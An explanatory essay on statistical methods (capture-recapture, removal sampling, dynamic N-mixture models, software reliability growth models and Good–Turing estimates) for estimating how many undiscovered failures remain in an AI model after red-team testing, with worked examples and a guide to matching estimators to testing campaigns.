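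Estimates based on repeated runs of one AI system can be far too low. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each on a fixed version of one production codebase. They removed duplicates and confirmed the findings through a staged review. The best combination, which used GLM-5.3, averaged 121 confirmed vulnerabilities per run and found 160 over both runs, so about 82 appeared in both. The two-list estimate of the total is at most 121 × 121/82, or about 179. All the combinations together found 265, so the estimate was too low by at least 86.

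The estimate is most misleading when a system finds the same failures every time, because it then suggests that none remain. In Tal and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort found the same 25 vulnerabilities from a reference list of 44 in all five scans. Any two of those scans would give an estimate of 25 × 25/25 = 25, with nothing left to find. The list isn't independent, since it came from a product that the researchers' own company sells, but two configurations of Claude Sonnet matched 36 of its entries, so Opus missed at least 11 vulnerabilities that another model reported.

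Larger experiments show a mixture of easy and very rare findings. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on 20 software repositories. An average run reported about 2,636 distinct findings, and another run repeated 57% of them, which gives a two-list estimate of about 4,600. The ten runs together produced 7,472 distinct findings. A model in which every finding is equally likely to appear in a run gave a total of 7,577, which would mean the search was nearly complete, but it fitted the data extremely badly, and the last five runs had added almost 1,800 new findings. The best-fitting model has a stable core of frequent findings and an unlimited number of rare ones.

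These findings include false alarms, so the comparison is less clear than the one with confirmed vulnerabilities. A panel of AI judges accepted 89% of a sample from one run, excluding undecided cases. The share of false alarms is probably higher in the combined list. Paina and colleagues reason that because a repository contains a finite number of bugs, an endless supply of new findings would eventually be almost all false alarms. False alarms could also keep adding to a red team's list if it keeps running an automated attacker.

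### Choosing a different kind of tester

Using a different model for the second list helps less than one might hope, because different models find and miss many of the same bugs. Paina and colleagues report that, among bugs that maintainers later fixed, other models found 87% of those that Luna had found in all nine runs considered, but only 5% of those it had never found. If the other models' success had depended only on the type of bug, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

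A bigger change of method may give more independent lists. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 penetration testers who could use a language model with 20 who could not. The first group found 104 distinct security problems, and the second found 62, including some that the first had missed. Together with an autonomous agent, the two groups found 128, so at least 38 problems were on both groups' lists, and the two-list estimate of the total is at most 170. That estimate could still be too low, since all 40 testers were human and may have shared habits.

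Testers with different specialities can produce the opposite error. Daishiro Hirashima's *VSAT* (2026), the preprint on security audits that Theodoro cites, treats each of several audit "lenses" as a separate capture occasion. If one lens tends to find the problems that another misses, their lists will overlap little even when few problems remain. Suppose half of the invented model's failures have a 0.5 chance of being found through one lens and a 0.1 chance through the other, and the rest have the reverse. Each lens finds 60 failures, but they share only 10, so the estimate is 360 when the true number is 200.

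Theodoro's study of agent logs gives the strongest evidence that the kind of list matters. In the final experiment, he replayed recorded agent sessions and shut down parts of the logging system, so that two logs lost records during the same outages. A third record showed the final state of the environment. His 95% intervals contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs when he used the third record with the logs, but in only 10 when he used the two logs alone. He had excluded another 23 runs for technical problems, and counting those as misses would lower the first result to 269 of 300.

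The third record, the end state, worked because it missed actions for different reasons than the two logs did. The logs were missing whatever happened during an outage, while the end state didn't show actions that the agent had later overwritten or undone. Two red teams with the same training, tools and deadline are more like the two logs, in that they are likely to miss the same failures.

From his five experiments, Theodoro derives six conditions for trusting such an estimate. Their red-team counterparts, in the right-hand column, are an interpretation.

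| Agent logs | Red team |
|---|---|
| No available counter numbers every action | Nobody has a complete list of failures |
| Records of the same action can be linked exactly | Analysts can tell when two records show the same failure |
| At least two logs cover every route an action can take, and neither loses whole batches | At least two teams cover every kind of attack, and neither skips whole groups of failures |
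| One record is of a different kind | One team uses a different method |
| That record is as likely to contain actions the other logs lost as any others | That team is as likely to find failures the others missed as any others |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | The interval allows for gaps in a team's coverage |

The estimate does not show whether these conditions hold. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show. The 95% intervals then contained the true value only 19% of the time, although they were barely wider than before. An auditor has to check the conditions by examining how the system works, and a red team would have to examine how its testers searched.

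### Allowing for dependence

An analyst can at least calculate how much the answer would change if the teams were dependent. The usual measure is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (found by both × found by neither) / (found only by team one × found only by team two)

A ratio of 1 means that the teams are independent. It is above 1 if the second team is more likely to find what the first team found. In the original example, 18 failures are on both lists and each team has 42 that the other missed, so the number nobody found is the odds ratio times 42 × 42/18, or 98. The total is therefore:

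N = 102 + 98 × odds ratio

A ratio of 1 gives 200, 1.5 gives 249 and 2 gives 298. The mixture of easy and hard failures corresponds to a ratio of about 2.4.

The range is hard to choose because two lists contain no information about the ratio. Theodoro tried intervals that allowed the ratio to lie anywhere from 1 to a stated limit, and with a limit of 1.5 they contained the true number in 271 of the 277 runs. But in one record, which was of a different kind from the others, the ratio for the two GLM-5.3 runs would have to be at least 5.7 to account for the vulnerabilities that the other combinations found. A red team that uses the same automated attacker twice should therefore treat the two-list estimate as a lower bound, provided it has confirmed the failures and matched them correctly.

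## Estimators that allow failures to appear and disappear

Many red teams will have patched their model after every round before anyone thinks of estimating how many failures remain. Their counts violate closure, but an analyst can still fit a statistical model of the change. Removal sampling assumes that each failure is gone once testers find it. The model of Dail and Madsen (2011) lets a population lose old members and gain new ones. Huynh and Hwang's model estimates the shared fraction, c. Each method gives a good estimate only if the AI model changed in roughly the way the method assumes.

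### Removal sampling

Biologists who net fish and keep them out of the water catch fewer on each attempt, and the speed of the decline indicates how many there were. Removal estimators, which date from 1938, apply this to patching. Round one finds n₁ = Np failures, the developer fixes them all, and an equally thorough second round finds n₂ = (N − n₁)p. Solving the two equations gives

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

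p = 1 − n₂ / n₁

If two rounds find 60 and then 42 failures, removal sampling estimates a total of 60²/(60 − 42) = 3,600/18 = 200 failures and a detection probability of 0.3. After the second round, an estimated 200 − 102 = 98 failures remain unfound. Estimators that assume closure give an infinite total for the same campaign. Removal sampling avoids this because it does not use repeat finds of the same failure.

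The removal estimate doesn't use the grid of categories either. It depends only on the total number of failures found in each round, so it was still 200 when the categories were fairly unequal and the developer patched everything. The Poisson formula for counts gave 103 in that case, just above the 102 already found.

If the analyst leaves repeats out of later counts, a failure counts as removed once it is listed, whether or not the developer has fixed it. If the developer repairs only 80% of the first 60, the second round finds about 45.6 failures, and using that count raises the estimate to 250. Leaving out the 3.6 repeats brings the count back to 42 and the estimate to 200. The method therefore works with a bug tracker that discards duplicates, even when the model version is frozen.

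The estimate is imprecise with two rounds because it depends on a small difference between two noisy counts. In the running example, its standard error is about 79, compared with 30 for two lists on a frozen version. The standard error falls to 36 with three rounds and 21 with four. In about 4% of two-round campaigns, the second count would be at least as high as the first by chance, and there would be no finite estimate.

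Removal sampling also depends heavily on equal effort. If the detection probability falls to 0.21 in the second round, testers find about 29 new failures. The estimated total is then 118, with 28 still to be found, when 111 actually remain. The estimate is also too low when some failures are harder to find than others. If half of the failures have a 0.5 chance of discovery and half have a 0.1 chance, the estimated total is 138, the same as the estimates from counts and from two lists. Testers find the easy failures first, so the number of new ones drops quickly while many hard ones remain.

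### Patches that remove more than the testers found

Suppose the patches fix all 60 known failures and also remove half of the 140 that testers had not found. The second round finds 21 of the remaining 70. The removal formula estimates a total of 3,600/39, or about 92. Testers have found 81, so about 11 seem to be left, but the true number is 49. This error is dangerous because it makes the model look much closer to failure-free than it is.

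More rounds do not reveal the error. If every set of patches generalises this way, the counts are about 60, 21, 7 and 3, each 35% of the one before. A model with 92 failures and a detection probability of 0.65 would produce the same expected counts. In general, each count is φ(1 − p) times the previous one, where φ is the fraction of unfound failures that survive each set of patches, and the counts determine only this product. According to Perry, Pope and colleagues (discussed below), Zhou and others had a similar problem when they tried to include survival in a removal model.

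An outside estimate of φ solves the problem. Suppose testers replay withheld failures and find that half survive a patch aimed at other failures. Then φ is 0.5 and 1 − p is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, so p is 0.3. The second version had 21/0.3 = 70 failures, and 49 remain.

New failures cause the opposite error. If the update that removes the first 60 failures also introduces 60 new ones, the second count is again 60 and the estimate is infinite. If it introduces 12, the second count is 45.6 and the estimate is 250, which implies that 144 failures remain when the true number is 106. *Open removal models with temporary emigration and population dynamics* notes that births, deaths and movement bias removal estimators of animals in the same way. It was written for managers of invasive species, who remove animals as developers remove failures.

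Unlike losses, a steady supply of new failures leaves a trace in the counts:

| New failures per update | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 42 | 29 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| 12 | 60 | 46 | 36 | 28 | 24 | 20 |

The upper row keeps falling towards zero, while the lower one levels off towards 12, the number of new failures that arrive with each update. In *Who needs closure?*, Perry, Pope and colleagues (2026) use this levelling-off to estimate arrivals. Their model describes fish that swim in and out of a netted area, with arrivals balancing departures. They simulated 50 sites with six removal samples each. The ordinary removal model estimated 1.43 to 1.50 times the true number of fish present, close to the number that had ever been in the area.

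Their own model removed most of this bias, but only when detection was good. With six samples and a constant arrival rate, the data determined all the parameters at a capture probability of 0.25 or more. With three samples, 0.25 was too low. If the arrival rate declined over time, the model needed six samples and a capture probability of at least 0.5. A red team with a detection probability of 0.3 would therefore need about six rounds and a fairly constant supply of new failures.

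One of their simulations resembles a patch that also removes failures the red team has not found. Fish that had been near the net swam faster afterwards, so uncaught fish left the area and the population fell. The estimates of density and capture probability were biased unless each sample caught 75% of the fish.

Perry and colleagues also netted real fish in California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, hauling a seine six times at each site, 2 to 13 minutes apart. They found clear signs of new arrivals among young Chinook salmon but not among bottom-dwelling fish. An ordinary removal model could have overestimated the number of salmon by 4% to 20%, and the error was larger when the hauls were further apart.

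### The same idea in software testing

Software engineers have used a version of removal sampling since 1972, when Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models of how a program becomes more reliable as people debug it. Their model uses the time between failures instead of the number per round. If a program starts with N faults and each contributes θ to the failure rate, the rate before the i-th failure is

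θ × (N − i + 1).

The formula assumes that engineers fix each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure and add no new ones. *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model* (Barendregt and van Pul, 1995) lists the same assumption for two later models, by Goel and Okumoto (1979) and by Littlewood (1980).

Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, report that the estimate of N is infinite whenever a least-squares line fitted to the times between failures does not slope upward. In one real program, the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures. *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* derives the probability of an infinite estimate when the model is true. By a normal approximation, this probability for a program with 200 equal faults is about 22% after 60 failures and about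 3% after 102.

More worryingly, the estimate often equals the number of faults already found, which implies that none remain. For one program, this happened from the 25th failure onwards, even though the program kept failing. In almost every data set that Littlewood and Sofer analysed, the model predicted higher reliability than the program turned out to have.

They explain part of the difficulty with a graph of the failure rate against the number of fixes. In the model, this graph is a falling straight line, and N is the number of fixes at which it reaches zero. The data come from the left end of the line, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate of N a lot. Their Bayesian version estimates the initial failure rate instead of N, and it predicted reliability better on all the data sets they compared.

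Differences in failure rate between faults are another likely cause of the optimism. Littlewood's 1980 model gives each fault its own failure rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, because large faults tend to show up early. Barendregt and van Pul report that it fitted some real data better than other models. However, its likelihood equations can have several solutions, and the likelihood can still be highest when the estimated total number of faults equals the number already found.

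Later models of imperfect debugging allow a repair to fail or to create a new fault. In a simple version, each repair succeeds with probability f and introduces a new fault with probability b. The average failure rate before the i-th failure is then

θ × {N − (f − b)(i − 1)}.

A program with N/(f − b) faults, each contributing θ(f − b) to the failure rate, would have the same rate if every repair were perfect. So an analyst can't separate the number of faults from the quality of the repairs using the failure times alone. The removal formula has the same error. It gives 250 for the running example with f = 0.8 and b = 0, or with f = 1 and b = 0.2, and it gives infinity when f and b both equal 1. To correct the total, an analyst needs f from replay and b from some other source.

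### Survival and recruitment

Dail and Madsen extended Royle's N-mixture model to populations that change. In red-team terms, a category starts with a Poisson number of failures, with mean λ. At each update, every failure survives with probability φ, and a Poisson number of new ones arrives, with mean γ. Each round then finds each failure present with probability p:

N₁ ~ Poisson(λ)

Nₜ₊₁ = Binomial(Nₜ, φ) + Poisson(γ)

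nₜ ~ Binomial(Nₜ, p)

The chance that a category with j failures has k after the update is a sum over the number of survivors, s:

P(j → k) = Σₛ Binomial(s; j, φ) × Poisson(k − s; γ),

where s runs from 0 to the smaller of j and k. If 30% of the failures vanish and an average of 1.2 arrive per category, a category with four failures has a 24% chance of having three afterwards. Most of that comes from two histories, in which three survive and none arrives, or two survive and one arrives.

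For each category, the likelihood adds up the probabilities of all possible histories. Leroy and Jarzyna explain in *Neural dynamic N-mixture model* how to calculate this sum by working backwards from the last round. As with the closed model, the calculation needs an upper limit on the number of failures per category. The *unmarked* package fits the model with a function that Chandler and Hostetler document in *pcountOpen*. The manual says that a single count per period is allowed, but that repeated counts within a period "can greatly improve the precision of the estimates".

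Two rounds are not enough to estimate the four unknowns, because they provide only two means and one covariance. Three rounds, each on a different version, are enough in principle. The covariance between rounds one and three is survival, φ, times the covariance between rounds one and two, so the ratio of the two covariances estimates φ. With 30% turnover, those covariances are 0.176 and 0.252, and with 50 categories each has a standard error of almost 0.2. Estimating φ to within 0.1 from this ratio alone would take about 3,000 categories. The full likelihood uses more of the data, but 50 categories are still very few.

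### What happens when the losses are patches

The Dail–Madsen model assumes that found and unfound failures are equally likely to survive. Patching violates this assumption, and the resulting error in the estimate depends on how many rounds the testers ran on each version.

Suppose the developer repaired 80% of the failures found in each round. The counts would then have the same distribution as those from a population of 760 failures with 76% survival between rounds, no new failures and a detection probability of 0.079. The Dail–Madsen model would converge on those values however many versions and categories the analyst had. The closure model also gave an estimate of 760 when each round had its own detection probability. Allowing for survival does not improve that estimate, because a failure that disappears after testers find it leaves the same record as one that is hard to find twice.

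The result is much better if the testers ran two rounds on the original version and two on the patched one. The rounds on the same version determine p, so the model recovers the original 200 failures and the 118 that remain after the repairs. It gets the reasons for the fall wrong, though:

| | Truth | Dail–Madsen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Failures before the patches | 200 | 200 |
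| Failures after the patches | 118 | 118 |
| Survival | 59% | 20% |
| New failures | 0 | 78 |

Failures that nobody found before the patches contribute nothing to the covariance between versions, so the statistical model can't distinguish those that survived from new failures. Its 20% survival estimate applies only to failures that had been found. A developer who relied on the table alone would conclude that the patches had created 78 failures, when they had created none.

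Ecological models can also estimate totals accurately while misestimating the rates that drive them. Bellier, Kéry and Schaub (2016), in *Simulation-based assessment of dynamic N-mixture models in the presence of density dependence*, simulated populations whose survival and recruitment varied with crowding and from year to year. The standard model estimated both rates inaccurately but estimated abundance and detection accurately.

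Replay can supply the missing information about survival. Ecologists get similar information from *known-fate* data, which record whether each radio-marked animal survived or died. *Estimating demographic parameters using a combination of known-fate and open N-mixture models* (2015) combines these records with counts of the marked animals' companions. In simulations, the combined model gave unbiased estimates of survival and recruitment that were more precise than those from typical known-fate methods. The model can also estimate survival separately for marked and unmarked animals, and doing so revealed some bias in the marked sample. A red team would need separate survival rates for found and unfound failures, because patches make the two rates very different.

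### How reliable the Dail–Madsen model is

Changes in detection probability (p) over time can bias estimates even without targeted patches. Zhao and Royle (2019), in *Dynamic N-mixture models with temporal variability in detection probability*, found this bias when they treated a varying p as constant. The model worked when they let p vary and had repeated counts within each period. It also worked without repeated counts if p varied randomly, but the variation would not be random if a judge got steadily worse at recognising disguised failures.

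*The importance of simulation assumptions when evaluating detectability in population models* (Monroe, Wann and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of a steady yearly decline in detection on simulated counts of sage-grouse. Uncorrected counts exaggerated the population's decline. The dynamic N-mixture model estimated the trend with little bias, provided that observers counted every site repeatedly within each year. It still underestimated the number of birds, because detection also varied with features such as age.

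New arrivals are hard to estimate when they are rare. In *Monitoring Animal Populations With Cameras Using Open, Multistate, N-Mixture Models*, Sirén, Hallworth and colleagues (2024) simulated cameras that recorded young and adult animals separately, with a detection probability of 0.2, and varied the number of sites, surveys and years. Overall, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 92% of the parameters. But when animals were abundant and an average of 0.01 new adults arrived per site each year, the interval for adult recruitment did not contain the true value in eight of the nine designs with 40 sites, and in three of the nine with 250. This model is therefore unlikely to help much if a red team has 50 categories in place of sites and wants to detect a few new failures.

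The fitting method can also affect the estimates. Leroy and Jarzyna fitted the same likelihood in two ways to 14 years of green woodpecker counts from 267 Swiss sites. A neural network estimated annual survival at 0.74, while a standard Bayesian analysis estimated 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.85. Leroy and Jarzyna describe overestimated survival as a known problem with the model. In red-team data, overestimating survival would make old failures look more persistent than they are.

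An experiment can make the estimates easier to interpret. *Using dynamic N-mixture models to test cavity limitation* compared flying squirrels at 56 sites, half of which were given nest boxes, and detected no effect of the boxes on survival or recruitment. A developer could aim patches at a random half of the categories and compare the two halves. But fine-tuning aimed at one half can also reduce failures in the other, which would make the patches look less effective than they were.

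### Estimating the shared fraction

Huynh and Hwang's model, which has both shared and round-specific failures, suits turnover that leaves the average number of failures unchanged. It describes variants fine-tuned separately from one base model, if they share some inherited failures and each adds its own. The Dail–Madsen model better describes successive updates.

The model uses yes-or-no records. Its likelihood is easiest to build from the probability that m particular rounds all find nothing in a category:

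z(m) = exp{ −cλ[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] − (1 − c)λpm }

The first term in the exponent covers the shared failures, which all m rounds must miss. The second covers the separate failures of each round. The probability that exactly y of T rounds find something is then

f(y) = C(T, y) Σₖ C(y, k) (−1)ᵏ z(T − y + k),

with k running from 0 to y. Multiplying f(y) over the categories gives the likelihood, which the computer maximises over λ, p and c. If some categories can never contain failures, the analyst adds ψ in the same way as for the zero-inflated N-mixture model.

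Three unknowns require at least three rounds, and adding ψ requires four, but these minimums are a poor guide to how much data is enough. If 30% of the failures in the running example differ from round to round, three rounds are expected to find no failures in 2.70 of the 50 categories. The closed model that matches the first two rounds, with 286 failures, predicts 2.76. The estimate of c from three rounds would have to be based on that difference of 0.06 categories.

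Huynh and Hwang fitted their own model to the simulated data for which the closed model had given misleading estimates. Its abundance estimates were nearly unbiased except with 200 sites, five visits and low detection, where they were off by 7.5% to 16%. The estimates became unstable when c was near 0, because almost no failures are then shared and the data determine only the product λp. When both p and c were low, some of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

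Their analyses of real animals show how much c depends on whether the model allows for sites that are always empty. The last column gives the improvement in AIC from allowing for them, which is negative when the simpler model has the better AIC.

| Species | c if any site can be occupied | c if some sites are always empty | Improvement in AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.93 | 0.51 | 9.9 |
| Blue jay | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
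| Catbird | 0.97 | 0.19 | −1.2 |
| Common yellowthroat | 0.88 | 0.56 | 3.8 |
| Tree swallow | 0.72 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| Song sparrow | 0.93 | 0.90 | −1.3 |

For the blue jay, one version of the model estimates perfect closure and the other estimates no shared birds, yet the two fit about equally well. Eleven visits to each location were not enough to show which version was right, and few red teams run that many rounds. In the larger fisher survey, the version with empty sites clearly fits better.

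### Testing for closure

An analyst can test closure by fitting the model twice, once with c free and once with c fixed at 1, and comparing the likelihoods. The usual chi-square table does not apply, because 1 is the highest value c can take. Huynh and Hwang recommend simulating many data sets from the fitted closed model and checking how often the difference is at least as large as in the real data. For the fisher, this happened in 0.6% of 10,000 simulations, so they rejected closure. They also rejected it for the yellowthroat, the tree swallow and the song sparrow.

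Failing to reject closure is much weaker evidence than rejecting it, because differences between categories can hide turnover. In the running example, slight differences (a negative binomial with α of about 13) would offset a 30% turnover, and the covariance would look like that of a frozen version with Poisson categories.

*A flexible framework for N-mixture occupancy models* (*Biometrics*, 2025) addresses unequal categories by combining c with a mixed gamma-Poisson distribution. Huynh and colleagues applied it to five species from the North American Breeding Bird Survey and 46 from its Swiss counterpart, and reported better accuracy where closure may not hold. The paper presents it as an occupancy framework, so its natural input is yes-or-no records. Huynh and Hwang's earlier preprint left count data to future work because the likelihood would have no explicit form and would be slow to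 compute.

The calculation is manageable for small counts. If K is the number of shared failures in a category, each round's count is the sum of a Binomial(K, p) number of shared finds and a Poisson number of separate finds with mean (1 − c)λp. For each K, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the rounds' counts and weights the product by the Poisson probability of K, then adds up the results over all K. Counts contain more information than yes-or-no records, but with three rounds the analyst would still need thousands of categories.

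This model cannot be used with one-way patching because it assumes the same average number of failures in every round. If the developer repairs 80% of found failures after each of four rounds, the number present falls from 200 to about 67 by the fifth round. Even a perfect estimate of the average over the five rounds would be 124, nearly twice the number left in the version the developer wants to release. Huynh and Hwang suggest that regression terms could let the average vary between visits, but they do not know whether this would work for populations that change over several seasons.

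### Matching the estimator to the campaign

| What happened between rounds | Estimator | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Closed N-mixture model, or two lists | At least two rounds, preferably more | Unequal categories (counts) or testers who miss the same failures (lists) |
| The developer patched found failures, and little else changed | Removal sampling on new finds only | Equal effort, preferably four rounds or more | Far too low if patches also remove unfound failures |
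| The same, with a steady supply of new failures | Perry and colleagues' open removal model | About six rounds and p of at least 0.25 | Confuses arrivals with poor detection |
| Failures came and went regardless of testing | Dail–Madsen model | Several rounds per version, or one round on each of three or more versions with very many categories | Poor estimates of survival and new failures |
| The developer patched between versions, with several rounds on each | Dail–Madsen model, for totals only | At least two rounds per version | Mistakes old, unfound failures for new ones |
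| Some failures changed, but the average number did not | Shared-fraction model | At least three rounds, or four with always-empty categories, and hundreds of categories | Unstable when few failures are shared |
| The developer repaired only some found failures, with one round per version | Removal sampling on new finds, or replay with two lists | A record of each failure | Counts that include repeats give a total far too high |

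## What the estimate can tell a release decision

A developer who knew exactly how many failures remained in a model would still not know how much harm they would cause. In the running example, two rounds on a frozen version leave about 98 failures unfound. If each appears in one conversation in 10 million, together they affect about 10 conversations per million. A single failure that appears in one conversation in 10,000 affects 100 per million.

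Software faults vary even more widely. A chart in slides by Hatton (2000), based on data from Adams (1984), sorts faults by the average time they take to cause a failure, from 1.6 to 5,000 years. One fault at the short end causes as many failures as about 3,000 at the long end.

Failures also differ in severity, and a total counts a rude reply the same as usable weapon instructions. Counting severe failures separately would help, but small numbers are hard to estimate. If 20 of the 200 failures are severe, the covariance between two rounds' counts of them is 0.036, with a standard error of about 0.032. On average, two lists would share fewer than two severe failures.

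The total is more useful for planning tests. With 98 failures unfound and a detection probability of 0.3, a third round on the same version should find about 29 new ones.

### A worst-case failure rate

A count can put a limit on risk if the developer also knows how much use the model has had. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, show that software that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

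N / (e × t)

after a usage time t, where e is about 2.718. A fault that causes failures at rate r has a probability of e^(−rt) of staying hidden for that long, so it contributes r × e^(−rt) to the expected rate. Frequent faults have probably come to light by then, and rare ones contribute little. The contribution is largest when r is 1/t, which gives the formula. In a later paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), they extend the theory to the chance of surviving a further period without a failure.

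If a model starts with 200 failures and developers fix each one as soon as it appears, the expected failure rate after 100,000 conversations is at most 1 in 1,359. This limit is proportional to the estimated number of starting failures, so an overestimate raises it. With 774, the estimate after the developer patches 80% of the found failures, the limit is 1 in 351, and with an infinite estimate there is no limit. The formula also assumes that repairs add no failures and that usage stays the same, so red-team attacks don't count as ordinary conversations.

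### Reporting the number

A reader can interpret an estimate only if the report identifies the version of the model, including its system prompt and filters, and defines what counts as a failure. In the running example, reasonable counting rules gave totals from 150 to 400 for the same behaviour.

The definition of a harm rate includes its unit, such as prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, so 4/328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive single responses, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful ones among the 1,640 sampled. In nine safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one measure of a harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

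The report also needs an interval. For two lists of 60 failures with 18 in common, an approximate 95% interval runs from 157 to 278, if the analyst uses a method that keeps it from falling below the 102 failures already found. For counts from two rounds, the 95% interval for the covariance includes zero, so the interval for the total has no upper limit. The report should state that there is no limit instead of giving the large number at which the software stopped.

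These intervals cover only sampling error. A sensitivity table can show how the estimate depends on the closure assumption. Under balanced turnover, where new failures replace the ones that disappear, an estimate that assumes closure is too high by a factor of 1/c, so the analyst multiplies it by c. The table applies this correction to a raw estimate of 286, from two rounds that each found 60 failures.

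| Shared fraction, c | Failures present | Detection probability | Failures present that nobody has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | 0.21 | 178 |
| 0.9 | 257 | 0.23 | 156 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.30 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 143 | 0.42 | 65 |

The last column refers to the second version and varies more than the total does, from 65 to 178. We can't tell from the counts which row is right, but replaying the failures from the first round can narrow the range. If 42 of the 60 still occur, c is about 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.82. The total is then between about 167 and 233, before allowing for sampling error in the 286.

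The table does not apply to one-way patching, which removes mainly the failures that testers found and does not replace them. When the developer patches 80% of the found failures, 76% of all failures survive and the raw estimate is 774. Multiplying 774 by 0.76 gives 588, but only 152 failures are present. Even multiplying by a c of 0.5 would give 387. A team in this position needs either an estimator that allows for patching or replay with a fresh search.

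### The chance of meeting an unseen failure

A release decision depends more directly on how likely users are to meet a failure that nobody has seen. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a log contains n encounters, and s failures appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

s / n.

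For example, a trial with real users might record 10,000 conversations, of which 200 contain a failure, with 30 failures appearing exactly once. The chance that the next conversation contains an unseen failure is then about 30/10,000, or 0.3%. Dividing instead by the 200 conversations that contain a failure gives 15%, the chance that the next failure a user meets is new.

The formula works because the expected number of failures seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters, is close to the expected missing mass. If each encounter has probability u of showing a particular failure, that failure appears exactly once in n encounters with probability n × u × (1 − u)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives u × (1 − u)^(n−1), the probability that the failure does not appear in n − 1 encounters and then appears in the next. Summed over all failures, this is the expected missing mass after n − 1 encounters.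 As an estimate of the missing mass after n encounters, it is slightly too high on average, because one more encounter can only reduce the missing mass.

The same argument works when failures are weighted by severity. If the analyst gives each failure a severity score, adds up the scores of the failures seen once and divides by n, the result estimates the expected severity of unseen failures per encounter. *Blind-Spot Mass* defines a similar risk-weighted measure. The weighted estimate will be unstable if a few very severe failures account for most of the risk, because it depends on whether one of them happened to appear.

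### An upper bound only on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose s/n as a guide to software releases. They note that ten defects in an obscure configuration menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Their n counts defect reports, so strictly s/n estimates the chance that the next report describes a new defect, not that the next user encounters one.

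They call s/n a conservative upper bound because it treats every defect seen once as if it came from an endless supply of unseen ones, although some are ordinary defects that happened to appear only once. They tested it on simulated software with 20 equally common defects:

| Reports, n | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples where the estimate reached the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
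| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The average estimate is above the average true value in every row. But with 25 reports, the estimate was too low in 47% of samples, so a developer who treated it as an upper limit would be wrong almost half the time. The 89% in the last row offers little reassurance, because in about 89% of those samples the reports already covered all 20 defects, so the true value was zero and no estimate could be too low. When a defect was still missing, the true value was at least 5%, and the estimate could reach that only if five or more defects had appeared exactly once, which is very unlikely after 100 reports.

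A real limit needs a margin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives one from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

of the true missing mass. For 95% confidence, the margin is more than 100 percentage points at n = 25, which is useless, and about 16 points at n = 1,000. With the 10,000 conversations in the earlier example, it is about 5 points, far larger than the estimate of 0.3%. Bringing it down to 0.1 points would take about 26 million conversations. The margin has to hold for every possible distribution of failures, so the actual error is usually smaller.

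Red-team logs do not suit the method well, because testers don't behave like users. The formula also assumes independent encounters, whereas a round in the running example finds each failure at most once. Two rounds produce 120 finds, including 84 failures found exactly once, so s/n is 70%, but only 49% of the third round's finds would be new. A team that discards duplicates would get 100% for any model, because every failure in its log would appear exactly once. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas reject public bug archives partly for this reason and recommend automatically recording how many users each defect affects.

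The estimate also depends on how finely analysts divide the failures. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, a study of wearable-sensor data, splitting 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, tilt and intensity increased the estimated share of conditions with too little data.

### Reports from several versions

The Good–Turing estimate describes one version of the software. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that an archive spanning many releases mixes samples from many populations.

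Pooling can make the estimate too low or too high. If 9,000 of the 10,000 conversations used an old version, and the update introduced many rare failures that together affect 2% of conversations, the 1,000 conversations with the new version would show about 20 of them, mostly once each. These add only 20/10,000, or 0.2 percentage points, to the pooled estimate, a tenth of the true figure. Failures that the update removed can make the estimate too high, because they stay in the log and those that appeared once still count towards it.

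Repairs can also expose failures that users could not reach before. If a program crashes at the sign-in screen, users who hit the crash can't see the defects beyond it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their method covers such hidden defects automatically, since no more users can reach them than reach the crash. This holds for the current software, but once developers fix a crash that affected 20% of users, all of those users can reach whatever lies behind it, and the old s/n does not limit what they will find.

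### Why Good–Turing overestimates risk in software testing

In automated software testing, the Good–Turing estimate can be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025, for ICSE 2026) studies fuzzing campaigns and defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input triggers an undiscovered bug. Fuzzing may run for a long time without finding a bug, so testers usually apply the Good–Turing formula to pieces of code that a test has run for the first time.

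This inflates the estimate because most new code contains no bug and one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. In an example from the paper, four pieces of code have appeared exactly once after 99 inputs, so the estimate is 0.04. The next input enters an unexplored region, which raises that count to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

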